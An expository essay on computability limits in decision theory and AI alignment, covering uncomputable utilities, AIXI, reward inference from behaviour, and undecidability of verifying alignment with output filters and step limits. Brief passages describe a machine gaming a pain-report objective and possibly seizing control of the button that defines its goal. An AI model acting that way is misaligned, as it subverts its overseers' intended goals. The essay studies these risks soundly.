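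This proof doesn't use the halting problem. As with the ravens, a halting oracle wouldn't help, because the missing information is in the part of the history that the program hasn't read. If the program instead receives the text of another program that generates the history, a halting oracle could determine whether a 1 ever appears, which is otherwise as hard as the halting problem.

The same argument proves that every computable utility function on endless histories is continuous, which means that for any history and any margin, there is a day after which no event can change the utility by more than that margin. The button function is discontinuous at 000..., because a press raises the utility by 1 however late it comes. Discounting removes the problem. If a first press on day n is worth 2^(−n), any history that begins with n zeros has a utility below 2^(−n), so a program can stop reading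 once that bound is within the required accuracy.

A continuous utility function can still be uncomputable. Suppose a first press on day n is worth 2^(−n) if the nth program halts on its own text, and nothing otherwise. This function is continuous because late presses hardly affect utility, but a program that computed it could decide the halting problem. In this case, a halting oracle would make the function computable.

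### Valuing propositions instead of histories

Demski uses the button to argue against what he calls "reductive utility", the view that a rational agent has a computable utility function defined on complete physical descriptions of the world. He notes that defenders of this view might be glad to rule out the button preferences, since they lead to paradoxes about procrastination. An agent loses nothing by waiting one more day to press the button, but if it waits every day, it never presses the button and loses everything.

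His alternative is the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. It assigns a probability P and a value V directly to propositions, such as "I press the button today". There need not be any complete histories, because it may always be possible to make a proposition more specific. The values only have to fit together. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

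To evaluate its options, the agent with the button needs only a probability that it will ever press, which it updates each day. Suppose it starts with a probability of 2^(−n−1) that it will first press on day n, and 1/2 that it will never press. Its expected utility is then 1/2. After n days without a press, its expected utility is 1/(2^n + 1), which is 1/3 after one day and 1/1,025 after ten. Pressing today always has an expected utility of 1, so the agent presses at once. It can calculate all these expected utilities even though no program computes the utility of every history.

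A reviewer of Demski's essay objected that this depends on choosing convenient probabilities. Suppose coin tosses select a self-delimiting program, and a machine presses the button on day n if that program halts after exactly n steps. A program can calculate the probability of any finite stretch of this history, because n steps use at most n coin tosses. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is Chaitin's Ω, whose digits no program can list. So the expected utility of the button preferences can be uncomputable even when the probability distribution is computable.

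The objection is correct, but an agent in this position can still rank many options. Pressing the button directly is better than relying on the machine, because Ω is less than 1. Running programs also gives the agent rising lower bounds on Ω. If Ω is above 0.3, the agent will eventually confirm that relying on the machine is better than a 30% chance of a press.

The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions and recommended understanding the computable ones first. That may be a sensible research priority, but it doesn't make the button preferences irrational. A more serious problem is that an agent with consistent beliefs may still never press the button. Demski considers agents that use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. He writes that if waiting has some benefit, such an agent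 could procrastinate forever while giving substantial probability to pressing later.

### From a ranking to a computable utility

A utility function can represent preferences that an agent already has, whether or not the agent ever calculates with it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a function exists if the agent's ranking of gambles satisfies three axioms:

1. The agent ranks any two gambles, allowing ties, and the ranking is transitive.
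2. If Q is at least as good as P, this stays true when the agent mixes each of them with the same third gamble in the same proportions.
3. No gamble is infinitely better or worse than another. If Q lies between P and R, some mixture of P and R is no better than Q, and some mixture is no worse.

One gamble is then at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. An agent that ranks gambles by the probability of ever pressing the button satisfies all three axioms. Its preferences are therefore rational by this standard, although its utility function is uncomputable.

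The classical theorem doesn't provide a program for calculating the utilities. *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (Lopez-Wild, 2024) proves that a computable utility function exists under two additional conditions. One is that there must be a list of simple outcomes that includes one as close as we like to any given outcome, and a program that can calculate the distance between any two outcomes on the list. The real numbers meet this condition, with the fractions as the simple outcomes, and so do infinite bit strings.

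The other condition is that the ranking is "computable continuous". A small enough change to a gamble must never undo a strict preference. For any simple gamble (one with finitely many simple outcomes and fractions as probabilities), there must also be a program that lists the regions making up all strictly better gambles, and another that does the same for all strictly worse ones.

A program can then calculate the utilities from comparisons with a standard gamble. Two simple gambles set the scale, R with utility 0 and a better one, S, with utility 1. To find the utility of an outcome between them, the program compares the outcome with gambles that give S with probability q and R otherwise. If the agent strictly prefers the outcome to a 30% chance of S, but strictly prefers a 31% chance of S to the outcome, the outcome's utility is between 0.30 and 0.31. Further comparisons narrow the range.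 The classical proof uses the exact value of q at which the agent is indifferent, but the program doesn't have to identify that value because it can approach it from both sides.

The button preferences don't satisfy the continuity condition. A history in which the first press comes on a very late day differs from 000... only in late bits, so the two are close in the space of bit strings. Yet any history with a press is better than a 50% chance of one, and 000... is worse than that chance.

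Lopez-Wild also proved a partial converse. A computable utility function yields preferences that meet the conditions if the space of outcomes is computably compact. A space is computably compact if, whenever a computable list of regions covers it, a program can find a finite part of the list that also covers it. Whether the converse holds without this restriction is an open question.

*Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand* (Richter and Wong 1996), a working paper that preceded their 1999 article on computable preference and utility, proves that a preference over bundles of goods, instead of gambles, is computable exactly when it has a computable utility function. The amounts in each bundle must be computable numbers. A preference is computable if a program that receives programs for the amounts in two bundles eventually confirms that the first is strictly better whenever it is.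 The result doesn't assume continuity, which follows from computability. But these utilities represent only the order of the bundles, so they don't determine how the agent ranks gambles between them.

Indifference is generally uncomputable, even for very simple preferences. Suppose someone always prefers more gold. One pile contains 1 gram, and the other contains 1 + 2^(−t) grams if a certain program halts after t steps, or 1 gram if it never halts. We can calculate both weights to any accuracy, but the person is indifferent exactly when the program never halts. The classical construction of a utility function requires knowing when the agent is indifferent, so Richter and Wong used only strict preferences.

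### When expected utility is uncomputable or infinite

Expected utility can be uncomputable even if the utilities and probabilities are computable. Suppose a lottery picks whole numbers i and t, starting from 1, with probability 2^(−i−t). It pays 2^t if the ith program halts on its own text after exactly t steps, and nothing otherwise. Running the program for t steps gives the payoff for any pair. If the ith program halts, it contributes 2^(−i−t) × 2^t = 2^(−i) to the expected payoff. The total is the same uncomputable number as the wave's height in the earlier example.

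This example relies on unlimited payoffs. If payoffs were at most 1 and the probabilities were computable, a program could add up the most likely cases and ignore the rest, since ignored cases with a total probability of one in a million could contribute at most a millionth. With the Solomonoff prior, however, even bounded utilities have uncomputable expectations. The expected value of a bet that pays 1 if the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the ratio that no program can compute for every history x.

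Unbounded utilities can also leave no finite expectation to compute. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent whose utility depends on an endless sequence of perceptions, each represented by a whole number. He makes two main assumptions:

1. The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's own program.
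2. For any whole number m, a program can find a finite series of perceptions that guarantees a utility above m, whatever comes later.

Solomonoff-style priors satisfy the first assumption. An agent whose utility is the first number it perceives satisfies the second. From these assumptions, de Blanc proves that the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility is always undefined.

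The proof uses a relative of the busy beaver function. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs when given the input 0. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that halts on 0, there is an environment that runs it and then gives the agent perceptions with a utility at least as large as the program's output, whatever the agent does. By the first assumption, the probabilities of these environments have a lower bound that is a computable function of n. For infinitely many n, B(n) is therefore larger than the reciprocal of the corresponding environment's probability. Each of these infinitely many environments adds at least 1 to the expected utility.

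Experience doesn't solve the problem, because the same construction works with environments that first reproduce everything the agent has seen so far. The agent's observations can't make such environments less probable. A halting oracle wouldn't solve the problem either.

de Blanc suggests four ways out:

- Use a bounded utility function. He thinks this may be the simplest solution, and it always makes expected utility finite. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already proved, in a similar setting, that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.
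- Consider fewer environments.
- Let utility depend on the world itself instead of the agent's perceptions. de Blanc compares his own assumption to supposing that people care only about their perceptions of their families and friends. Expected utility might still diverge for other reasons.
- Use an uncomputable utility function. His example is a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the perceptions. This is unbounded but has a finite expectation if the nth program on a list has a weight proportional to 2^(−n). With weights of 2^(−K), which are common in this field, the expectation is infinite again.

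The agent can compare some policies even when their expected utilities are infinite. If one policy does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, the agent can reasonably prefer the first.

### What the missing probability means

Even with a bounded utility function, an agent with a Solomonoff-style prior has to deal with the probability that goes missing when programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the agent's expected utility depends on how one interprets this missing probability. One common interpretation is that it is the chance that the agent dies, so the utility function has to give a value to histories that end. Another is that the agent doesn't know how the history continues. For this case, they calculate expected utility for every way of assigning the missing probability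 to possible continuations and take the lowest result, which is a Choquet integral.

Whether the end of an interaction is interpreted as death or as ignorance of what follows can change which policy is best. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action that pays 1 and a risky action that pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before it pays. The payment at step t counts for 2^(−t) of its face value. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1. If the end is death and pays nothing more, always choosing the risky action has a value of 2/3. If the agent is only ignorant of what follows, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step, the lowest possible payment in this example, so the risky policy has a value of 4/3. The two interpretations agree if the lowest possible payment is 0.

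Treating the missing probability as ignorance has a computational advantage. If the utility function is continuous and never negative, and programs can produce rising lower bounds on it and on the probabilities, then a program can also produce rising lower bounds on the expected utility. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that this advantage justifies pessimism about the unknown. Better computability doesn't show whether an environment that stops responding has killed the agent.

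### Choosing the best action

Some decision problems have no best action. Wyeth and Hutter give a version of the button case in which a first press on day t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pressing is worth 0. The agent should press at some point, but pressing a day later is always better. They prove that an optimal policy exists in their setting whenever the utility function is continuous, which this one is not.

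Even when a best action exists and the expected utilities are computable, there may be no program that always finds that action. Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B, and the payoffs depend on what a program X does when run on its own text.

- If X stops after t steps and outputs 0, A pays 2^(−t) and B pays nothing.
- If X stops after t steps and outputs 1, B pays 2^(−t) and A pays nothing.
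- Otherwise neither pays anything.

We can compute the payoffs by running X for k steps. If X stops by then, we know them exactly, and if not, both are below 2^(−k). No chance is involved, so each action's expected utility is its payoff.

Suppose a program C always picks a best action, choosing either one when the payoffs are equal. We can write a program D that, given the text of X, outputs 1 if C picks A in the case built from X and 0 if C picks B. In the case built from D, if C picks A, then D outputs 1 and only B gives a payoff. If C picks B, then D outputs 0 and only A gives a payoff. C makes the wrong choice either way, so C cannot exist.

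This limit reduces the agent's payoff very little. If the agent accepts a loss of up to a small amount ε, it can calculate both payoffs to within ε/2 and choose the action with the higher estimate. It will make the wrong choice only when the payoffs are nearly equal.

For continuous choices, Richter and Wong cite examples, which go back to Georg Kreisel, of a computable utility function with no computable best bundle among those a shopper can afford. They prove that a computable best bundle exists if the utility function is quasiconcave, which means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. Economists often make this assumption anyway. If there is only one best bundle for every combination of prices and income, a program can also calculate it from those numbers.

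### How uncomputable AIXI is

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. It weights these environments with a Solomonoff-style prior and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones usually count for less.

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is uncomputable whatever universal machine defines the prior. If AIXI's policy were computable, there would be a computable environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows the policy, and reward 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following the policy. But this environment has some fixed weight w in the prior, and because it correctly predicts what AIXI observes, its probability never falls below w. The expected value of deviating would therefore always be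 at least w. The policy would eventually stop being the best one, which contradicts the assumption that it is AIXI's policy.

How far AIXI is from being computable depends partly on how one defines expected reward. Hutter's original definition for an endless future counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose that one action pays 1 and ends the environment, while another pays 0.01 and leads to an endless future without rewards. The original definition favours the second action. Leike and Hutter also studied a revised definition that counts every reward the agent receives. For agents with an endless, discounted future, they proved that these levels are sufficient:

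| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, revised definition | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| AIXI, original definition | Limit computable with an oracle for whether programs halt on every input | Limit computable with a halting oracle |

In each row, settling for an action within ε of the best lowers the level by one, because the agent no longer has to determine whether two actions are exactly equal in value. The agent can also shrink ε towards zero over time, which makes the resulting losses arbitrarily small.

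Under the original definition, AIXI is not limit computable for some universal machines, even if it only has to come within ε of optimal. Under the revised definition, an agent within ε of optimal is limit computable for every universal machine. This agent meets Leike and Hutter's goal of finding an ideal agent that an ordinary machine could approximate. But as with limit-computable predictors, there is no general way to tell when the approximation is good enough to act on.

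AIXI's uncomputable choices can sometimes involve large differences in reward. Leike and Hutter constructed a universal machine whose prior gives substantial weight to an environment with two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. The other starts a program and gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the program halts, but if it never halts, the environment never responds again. An agent within 1/9 of optimal has to choose the second action exactly when the program halts. No computable agent can get all such choices right, even though the two actions are not nearly tied in value. But the result depends on a universal machine built for the purpose, so it doesn't show that every version of AIXI faces choices like this.

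### Acting on an uncomputable utility

An agent doesn't need to calculate utilities to have preferences. Lopez-Wild quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that a rational agent need not even have the concept of utility, as long as someone who knew the agent's preferences could represent them with a utility function. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think the mind does calculate with utilities, and an uncomputable utility function is a greater difficulty for their view. But even such a mind only has to compare the options it faces, and a program can rank any finite number of options correctly with a lookup table.

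Uncomputable utilities can also be easy to rank. Suppose an agent's worst outcome has utility 0, its middle outcome has utility Ω and its best outcome has utility 1. No program can calculate Ω to arbitrary accuracy, but ranking the three outcomes is trivial. The agent has difficulty only with some choices involving gambles, such as choosing between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. A program that made this choice correctly for every q could be used to calculate Ω.

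The agent can still do well by comparing q with the current lower bound on Ω, taking the middle outcome if q is below the bound and the gamble otherwise. It makes a mistake only if q lies between the bound and Ω, and the expected utility it loses is at most the gap between them. More computing shrinks this gap towards zero, although no program can calculate how large it still is.

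## Inferring what someone values

The agents in the last section already had preferences, and the question was what they could calculate. Someone who wants to act on another person's preferences first has to find out what they are. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, mention arguments that an accurate description of human values may be uncomputable because the values "may give rise to contradictions". They make the remark in passing, and their own proofs assume a computable function that judges a system's outputs. But contradictory values and uncomputable values are different things, and people often mix them up with three others. Here are the five claims, with an example of each:

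1. **Values are uncomputable.** No program gives the right value in every one of infinitely many cases. For example, a collector values a program at 1 if it halts and at 0 if it doesn't.
2. **Values are complex.** Every program that gives the right values is long. For example, a listener likes about half of 10,000 songs, in no pattern at all.
3. **Behaviour underdetermines values.** Different values fit everything the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is even stronger.
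4. **Values are inconsistent.** No ranking satisfies all of the person's judgements. For example, someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea.
5. **Values are not yet settled.** Nothing so far determines the value in some cases. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives the example of people who want a machine to be transparent, by which they mean that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The machine later learns to give clear explanations that don't match its internal processing, and the old idea of transparency doesn't determine whether these count.

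Only the collector's values are uncomputable, even though they are simple, consistent and settled. A program can store the listener's tastes in a table of 10,000 bits. Alice's two possible reward functions for this hand and the three preferences about drinks fit in tiny tables. A program can apply either meaning of transparency, and until people settle on one, there is no correct function for programs to fail to compute.

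Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, similarly separates the problems of deciding which values a system should follow, finding out what people want, and keeping up as their values change. Keeping up is especially hard if the system itself changes those values, as when widespread use of AI leads people to accept machines that act on their own. A designer then has to predict how people will respond to the system, much as a forecaster has to allow for the effects of publishing a forecast. But values that change every year can still be computable in each year.

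### Principles that no ranking satisfies

For the remark about contradictions, Melo and colleagues cite Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. Eckersley discusses theorems from population ethics, which compares populations that differ in size and welfare. One of them, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts from four plausible conditions. In slightly simplified form:

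1. There is some population of equally and very well-off people that is at least as good as any population whose members all have lives barely worth living.
2. Making everyone better off and adding more people with lives worth living doesn't make a population worse.
3. For any well-off group, there is a larger, worse-off group such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the same welfare, at any chosen level between the two.
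4. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

Suppose that 1,000 people at welfare level 100 are a population of the kind the first condition describes, and that lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living. The second condition implies that raising the 1,000 people to level 101 and adding many people at level 1 would be no worse. The third implies that if the added group is large enough, having everyone at level 2 would be at least as good as that. The fourth implies that having everyone at level 3 would be better than having everyone at level 2. So the huge population at level 3 is better than the original 1,000 people, which contradicts the first condition.

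The theorem shows that no ranking, computable or not, satisfies the conditions, so a halting oracle wouldn't help. A program can easily detect the conflict by storing the four comparisons and checking whether they form a cycle.

Eckersley considers two ways of handling such a cycle. A system can leave some pairs of populations unranked. He proves that to avoid reversing any comparison in the cycle, it must leave at least two of them open, because any three determine the fourth. It can also assign probabilities to different rankings. In a cycle of n comparisons, at least one then has a probability of at least 1/n of being violated. With four comparisons, a program can achieve this minimum by giving probability 1/4 to each of four rankings that violate different comparisons.

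Spizzirri objects to incomplete rankings because a system that acts must eventually choose one option. This is true, but a program can choose by a default rule or a coin toss. The remaining objection is that the person's values don't justify the choice, which is reasonable but has nothing to do with computability.

### A table of someone's verdicts

A person's yes/no verdicts on any list of 300 moral cases form one of 2^300 possible tables. As with any finite list of questions, some program contains the right table. If she has no view about some cases, the table can include "undecided" as a third verdict. Her answers may also depend on the order of the questions, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 survey study of this effect. The table then needs an entry for each order, so it is enormous but still finite.

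We can know that this program exists without knowing what she thinks. Suppose she has answered 200 of the questions with "yes" or "no", and we know that she has a view on the other 100. Her answers still fit 2^100 tables. An unlimited computer could list them all, but it couldn't determine which one is hers without more evidence or some assumption about how her verdicts are related. The simplest way to get the evidence is to ask her the remaining questions.

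A person will consider only finitely many cases in her life. So even if her values were uncomputable over some infinite range of cases, a program could still contain every verdict she will ever give.

### How complex human values are

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, has long argued that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that evaluates outcomes as people would is long. The main argument for this is that short rules tend to leave out things we care about. For example, a hospital machine told to minimise the pain patients report could keep them all permanently sedated. If its designers prohibited sedation, it could still discourage patients from reporting pain.

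The claim that values are complex is incomplete until someone specifies whose values it is about. One person's current verdicts, her verdicts after long reflection, and some combination of everyone's verdicts are different functions, and their complexities may differ. Complexity also depends on the choice of programming language, so "complex" has to mean complex in ordinary programming languages.

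Nobody can prove that values are very complex. By Chaitin's theorem, ZFC can't prove that a table of someone's verdicts has a complexity of, say, a million bits, even if it does. Failing to find a short rule for the verdicts is some evidence that they are complex, but there may be a pattern that nobody has noticed.

An upper bound is easier to establish. If a neural network stored in 100 gigabytes evaluated every case correctly, the complexity of the values would be at most 800 billion bits plus the length of the program that runs the network.

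Values with a long description may still be learnable from data. Suppose some program of a million bits correctly classifies actions as acceptable or unacceptable within a fixed time limit. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of this length or shorter. If a program is wrong in more than 1% of cases, the chance that it agrees with m correctly labelled random examples is less than 0.99^m. With 70 million examples, the chance that at least one of the programs with this error rate agrees with all of them is below one in 10^4,000. So any program of at most a million bits that fits the examples is almost certainly right in at least 99% of new cases from the same source.

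Trying all these programs would take far too long, so a practical learner needs a better search method. However, the calculation shows that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the length of the description. Complexity is therefore a much weaker obstacle than uncomputability. But the calculation assumes that the examples are labelled correctly, and someone's behaviour doesn't come with labels that distinguish what she wanted from what she did by mistake.

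People disagree about what the complexity of values implies for AI. Yudkowsky's claim was about how much information has to go into a machine's own goals. He wrote in 2024 that he had never meant that a superintelligent machine would find human values hard to understand or predict. One critic replied that language models have brought us closer to a function that reliably evaluates outcomes. With such a function, designers would only have to make the machine care about what the function computes, and referring to a function takes little information.

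Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows how to make a machine care about any chosen thing. He added that the function needs some physical form, such as a person who presses a button, and that the machine might take control of the button. The critic was more optimistic that human supervisors could stay in control, partly because evaluating something is usually easier than producing it.

Much of this dispute would remain even if human values were simple. Suppose training gave a machine a random goal, with a probability of about 2^(−n) for any particular goal that takes n bits to describe. Even a 100-bit goal would have almost no chance of being chosen. The complexity of human values matters if designers can give a machine a short goal but not a long one. Even then, a short reference to a learned function might be enough, if the designers can make the machine follow it.

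### Planners and rewards

Suppose that Maya drinks iced water on every hot day and tea on every cold day. The obvious explanation is that she likes cold drinks in hot weather and hot drinks in cold weather. But two other explanations fit equally well:

| | Reward for the drink she chooses | Reward for the other drink | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Maya | 1 | −1 | Takes the highest reward |
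| Anti-rational Maya | −1 | 1 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Indifferent Maya | 0 | 0 | Follows the same routine whatever the rewards |

All three explanations predict the same drink every day, but they imply different ways to help her. A machine that acted on the anti-rational explanation would bring her tea on hot days. Observing her for longer doesn't rule out that explanation, since we can reverse the rewards for every choice she makes, including what she says. If she says that she likes tea in winter, we can interpret saying so as one more choice of the option with the lowest reward.

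Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this. A policy gives a person's action in every state of the world, and a reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 for each action in each state. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all the person's skills and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π, the planner that ignores the rewards and always outputs π is compatible with π when paired with any reward function.

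One can also reverse any explanation, including a realistic one with many human biases. Let −p be the planner that treats a reward function R as p would treat −R. The two minus signs then cancel, giving (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the opposite values fit the behaviour exactly as well as the original ones.

Choosing the wrong reward function can lead to a result far short of the best one. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever a machine does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest shortfall that any course of action could have under any reward function.

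More computing power wouldn't help an observer infer what a person values. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy and can predict them perfectly in every state. The observer still has to determine which compatible pair of planner and reward function is the right one, and a halting oracle provides no information about that.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

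When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help when inferring what someone values. If the shortest program for Maya's whole policy has a million bits, any compatible planner and reward function together take at least about a million bits, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy.

Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. One combines a reward of 0 for everything with a planner that contains the policy. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy prescribes, and 0 for all others, with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Each needs only a few instructions beyond the policy. If the second pair were correct, Maya would never make a mistake, because whatever she did would be what she wanted.

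A reasonable pair would separate her aims from her errors. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this takes much more information than the policy alone. They point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people change their minds about which choices are rational. Even a well-known bias has many details. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

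The problem of reversed rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture. In any reasonable programming language, adding the two minus signs changes the length of the description by at most a small constant. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, even a 20-bit difference would make the shorter pair about a million times more probable. But the theorem doesn't determine which pair is shorter, because that depends on the language, which is unrelated to what Maya wants.

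Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem either, because the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself. One could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would still allow other absurd pairs, in which the policy is split between the two.

### What breaks the tie

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. For example, they might assume that people usually choose what they like, or that people are mostly sincere about what they want. Either assumption would count against the hypothesis that Maya is anti-rational. The theorem therefore shows that inferring what other people want requires a premise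 about how wanting is related to behaviour. It doesn't show that we can't know what they want.

How someone reaches a decision may also be evidence of what they value. If Alice's program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above 1/2, she seems to want the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is *below* 1/2, she seems to want him to win. These inferences only work if the variables in her program mean what their names suggest. A human brain has no such labels, so interpreting it would also require assumptions.

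Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of David Hume's principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone, and Spizzirri uses the same principle to argue against learning values from behaviour. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because what Maya wants is itself a fact about her, even if her behaviour doesn't reveal it. Knowing the right reward function still wouldn't settle whether she ought to get what she wants.

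### The engineer and the railway switch

Some arguments attribute the difficulty to moral questions themselves. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Matthias Englert, Sandra Siebert and Martin Ziegler describe four dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In the first, the trolley will hit either playing children or a group of workers, so neither option is clearly right. In the second and third, an observer must decide whether to shoot a villain who seems about to send the trolley towards the workers. The observer does not know that in one case the villain is changing her mind, and in the other rust has jammed the switch.

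In the fourth dilemma, the villain claims to have reformed and has written software to control the switch. A robot with full access to the code must release her if the software never sends a train onto a closed track, and keep her in custody if some input would make it do so. No program makes the right decision for every possible piece of software, even if the software always finishes quickly, because it is undecidable whether any input triggers a marked instruction, as the first section explained.

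This argument supplies the reduction that Passamonti's lacked, because it translates every halting question into a question about the right action. But the difficulty is factual rather than moral. Englert and colleagues stipulate that releasing her is right if the software is safe and wrong if it isn't, but no program can always determine what the software will do. A halting oracle would solve the robot's problem without any moral insight, but it would not help in choosing between the children and the workers.

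The same construction makes many trivial questions undecidable, such as whether a vending machine's software will ever give away a free drink. Almost any question about the behaviour of arbitrary programs is undecidable, so the result reveals little about ethics in particular.

The robot also faces one engineer with one piece of software, so there may well be a proof that settles the case. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring producers to submit a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. The robot would then only have to check the proof, which a program can always do. The rule would exclude some safe software whose developers can't prove that it is safe. In the story, that might keep an innocent engineer in custody, but a regulator can just refuse to approve the product.

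### The time it takes to find the best action

Even computable moral problems can take too long to solve. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) analyses how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem. He begins with an agent that has an oracle for consequences, which immediately gives the moral value of any action or plan. The agent can then easily choose the best of n single actions by checking each one.

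Choosing the best combination of actions is much harder if the value of a combination can differ from the sum of its actions' values. With 30 possible actions there are 1,073,741,823 combinations, and checking one per second would take about 34 years. If the order of the actions matters too, even four actions give 64 possible plans. Because the values follow no known pattern, any plan the agent skips might be the best.

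Here the difficulty comes partly from the values, since the oracle handles prediction. Evaluating any given plan takes only one step, so the hard part is searching among the plans. If the values of separate actions added up, the agent could just take every action with a positive value.

Without the oracle, the agent has to predict consequences. A common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of events depend on one another. Calculating probabilities in such networks, either exactly or approximately, is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for all networks would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. For some networks, such as a simple chain of causes, the calculation is fast. An agent with completely different values would face the same difficulty, because it is entirely about prediction.

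Stenseke also cites a proof that the problem of acting optimally forever in a partly observable environment is undecidable. The rewards are given in advance, so the difficulty again isn't in knowing what is valuable. The result applies only to exactly optimal behaviour. As the last section explained, an agent that knows a computable environment and discounts later rewards can compute an action within any chosen margin of the best.

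From these and other results, Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is fair if a perfect machine must quickly find the exact optimum in every possible case. He sets approximate solutions aside because someone would have to justify how far from the best is acceptable, and even a guaranteed limit on that distance can be large. How far is acceptable is a real moral question, but human decision-makers face it too. He also notes that many consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, use the best outcome as a standard for evaluating actions and don't expect anyone to calculate it before acting.

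## Deciding whether a program acts on given values

Suppose someone has settled which values matter and written a program that correctly judges whether any output respects them. It may still be hard to tell whether another program always produces acceptable outputs. AI researchers call a system aligned if it does what its designers intend. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, the published version of the preprint discussed in the last section, argue that no general method can determine whether a system is aligned. In outline:

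1. An AI model is a program M that takes an input i and returns an output M(i).
2. A judge J is a program that takes an input and an output and either accepts or rejects the output. For every input it accepts at least one output, and for some input it rejects at least one.
3. M is aligned if J accepts M(i) for every input i.
4. Whether M is aligned depends only on the function that M computes, and some programs are aligned while others are not.
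5. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every M whether M is aligned.

Melo and colleagues also describe a program that any proposed verifier would classify wrongly, much as any halting tester fails on D. The program runs the verifier on the program's own text. If the verdict is "aligned", it returns an output that J rejects, and if the verdict is "not aligned", it returns only outputs that J accepts.

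The conclusion follows from the premises, but step 3 doesn't cover programs that run forever on some inputs. If running forever counts as acceptable, a machine can confirm every failure by running M on all inputs in parallel until J rejects an output. If it counts as a failure, no machine can confirm every failure or every success. Given any program A, we can write a model that runs A on the input and then searches for an output that J accepts. This model is aligned exactly if A halts on every input, and deciding that is harder than the halting problem.

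### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues propose that designers start with a few programs they have proved to be aligned, and combine them only by operations they have proved to preserve alignment. Every program built this way is aligned, and there are infinitely many such programs, so they don't conclude that aligned AI is impossible.

When we build a program from parts we have proved aligned, we must also prove that the operations combining them preserve alignment. Suppose J accepts a number if it is at most 10 more than the input. A program that adds 10 is aligned, but feeding its output into a second copy adds 20, which J rejects. Running two aligned programs side by side and returning one of their answers does preserve alignment.

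The most useful operation Melo and colleagues describe is a filter. It runs a model and passes the output to J. If J rejects the output, the filter replaces it with one that J accepts. The filtered system is aligned whatever the model does, so nobody has to analyse the model. But the system has to run J every time, and the replacement may be useless to the person who asked. They note that the main difficulty is then writing J.

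The filter works only if the model produces an output to check. Many neural networks pass numbers through a fixed series of layers, so they always halt. A language model generates its answer piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers set a maximum length. If another program calls the language model repeatedly to run it as an agent, that outer loop may also run forever. The judge checks only one output at a time, so its approval of each output doesn't guarantee anything about the agent's overall behaviour.

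Melo and colleagues would therefore require the whole agent to reach a final state after a limited number of steps, for example by using a counter. They suggest a limit of about 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second could run 2^80 steps in two weeks. They also propose having only about 32 final states, so that human specialists could examine each one.

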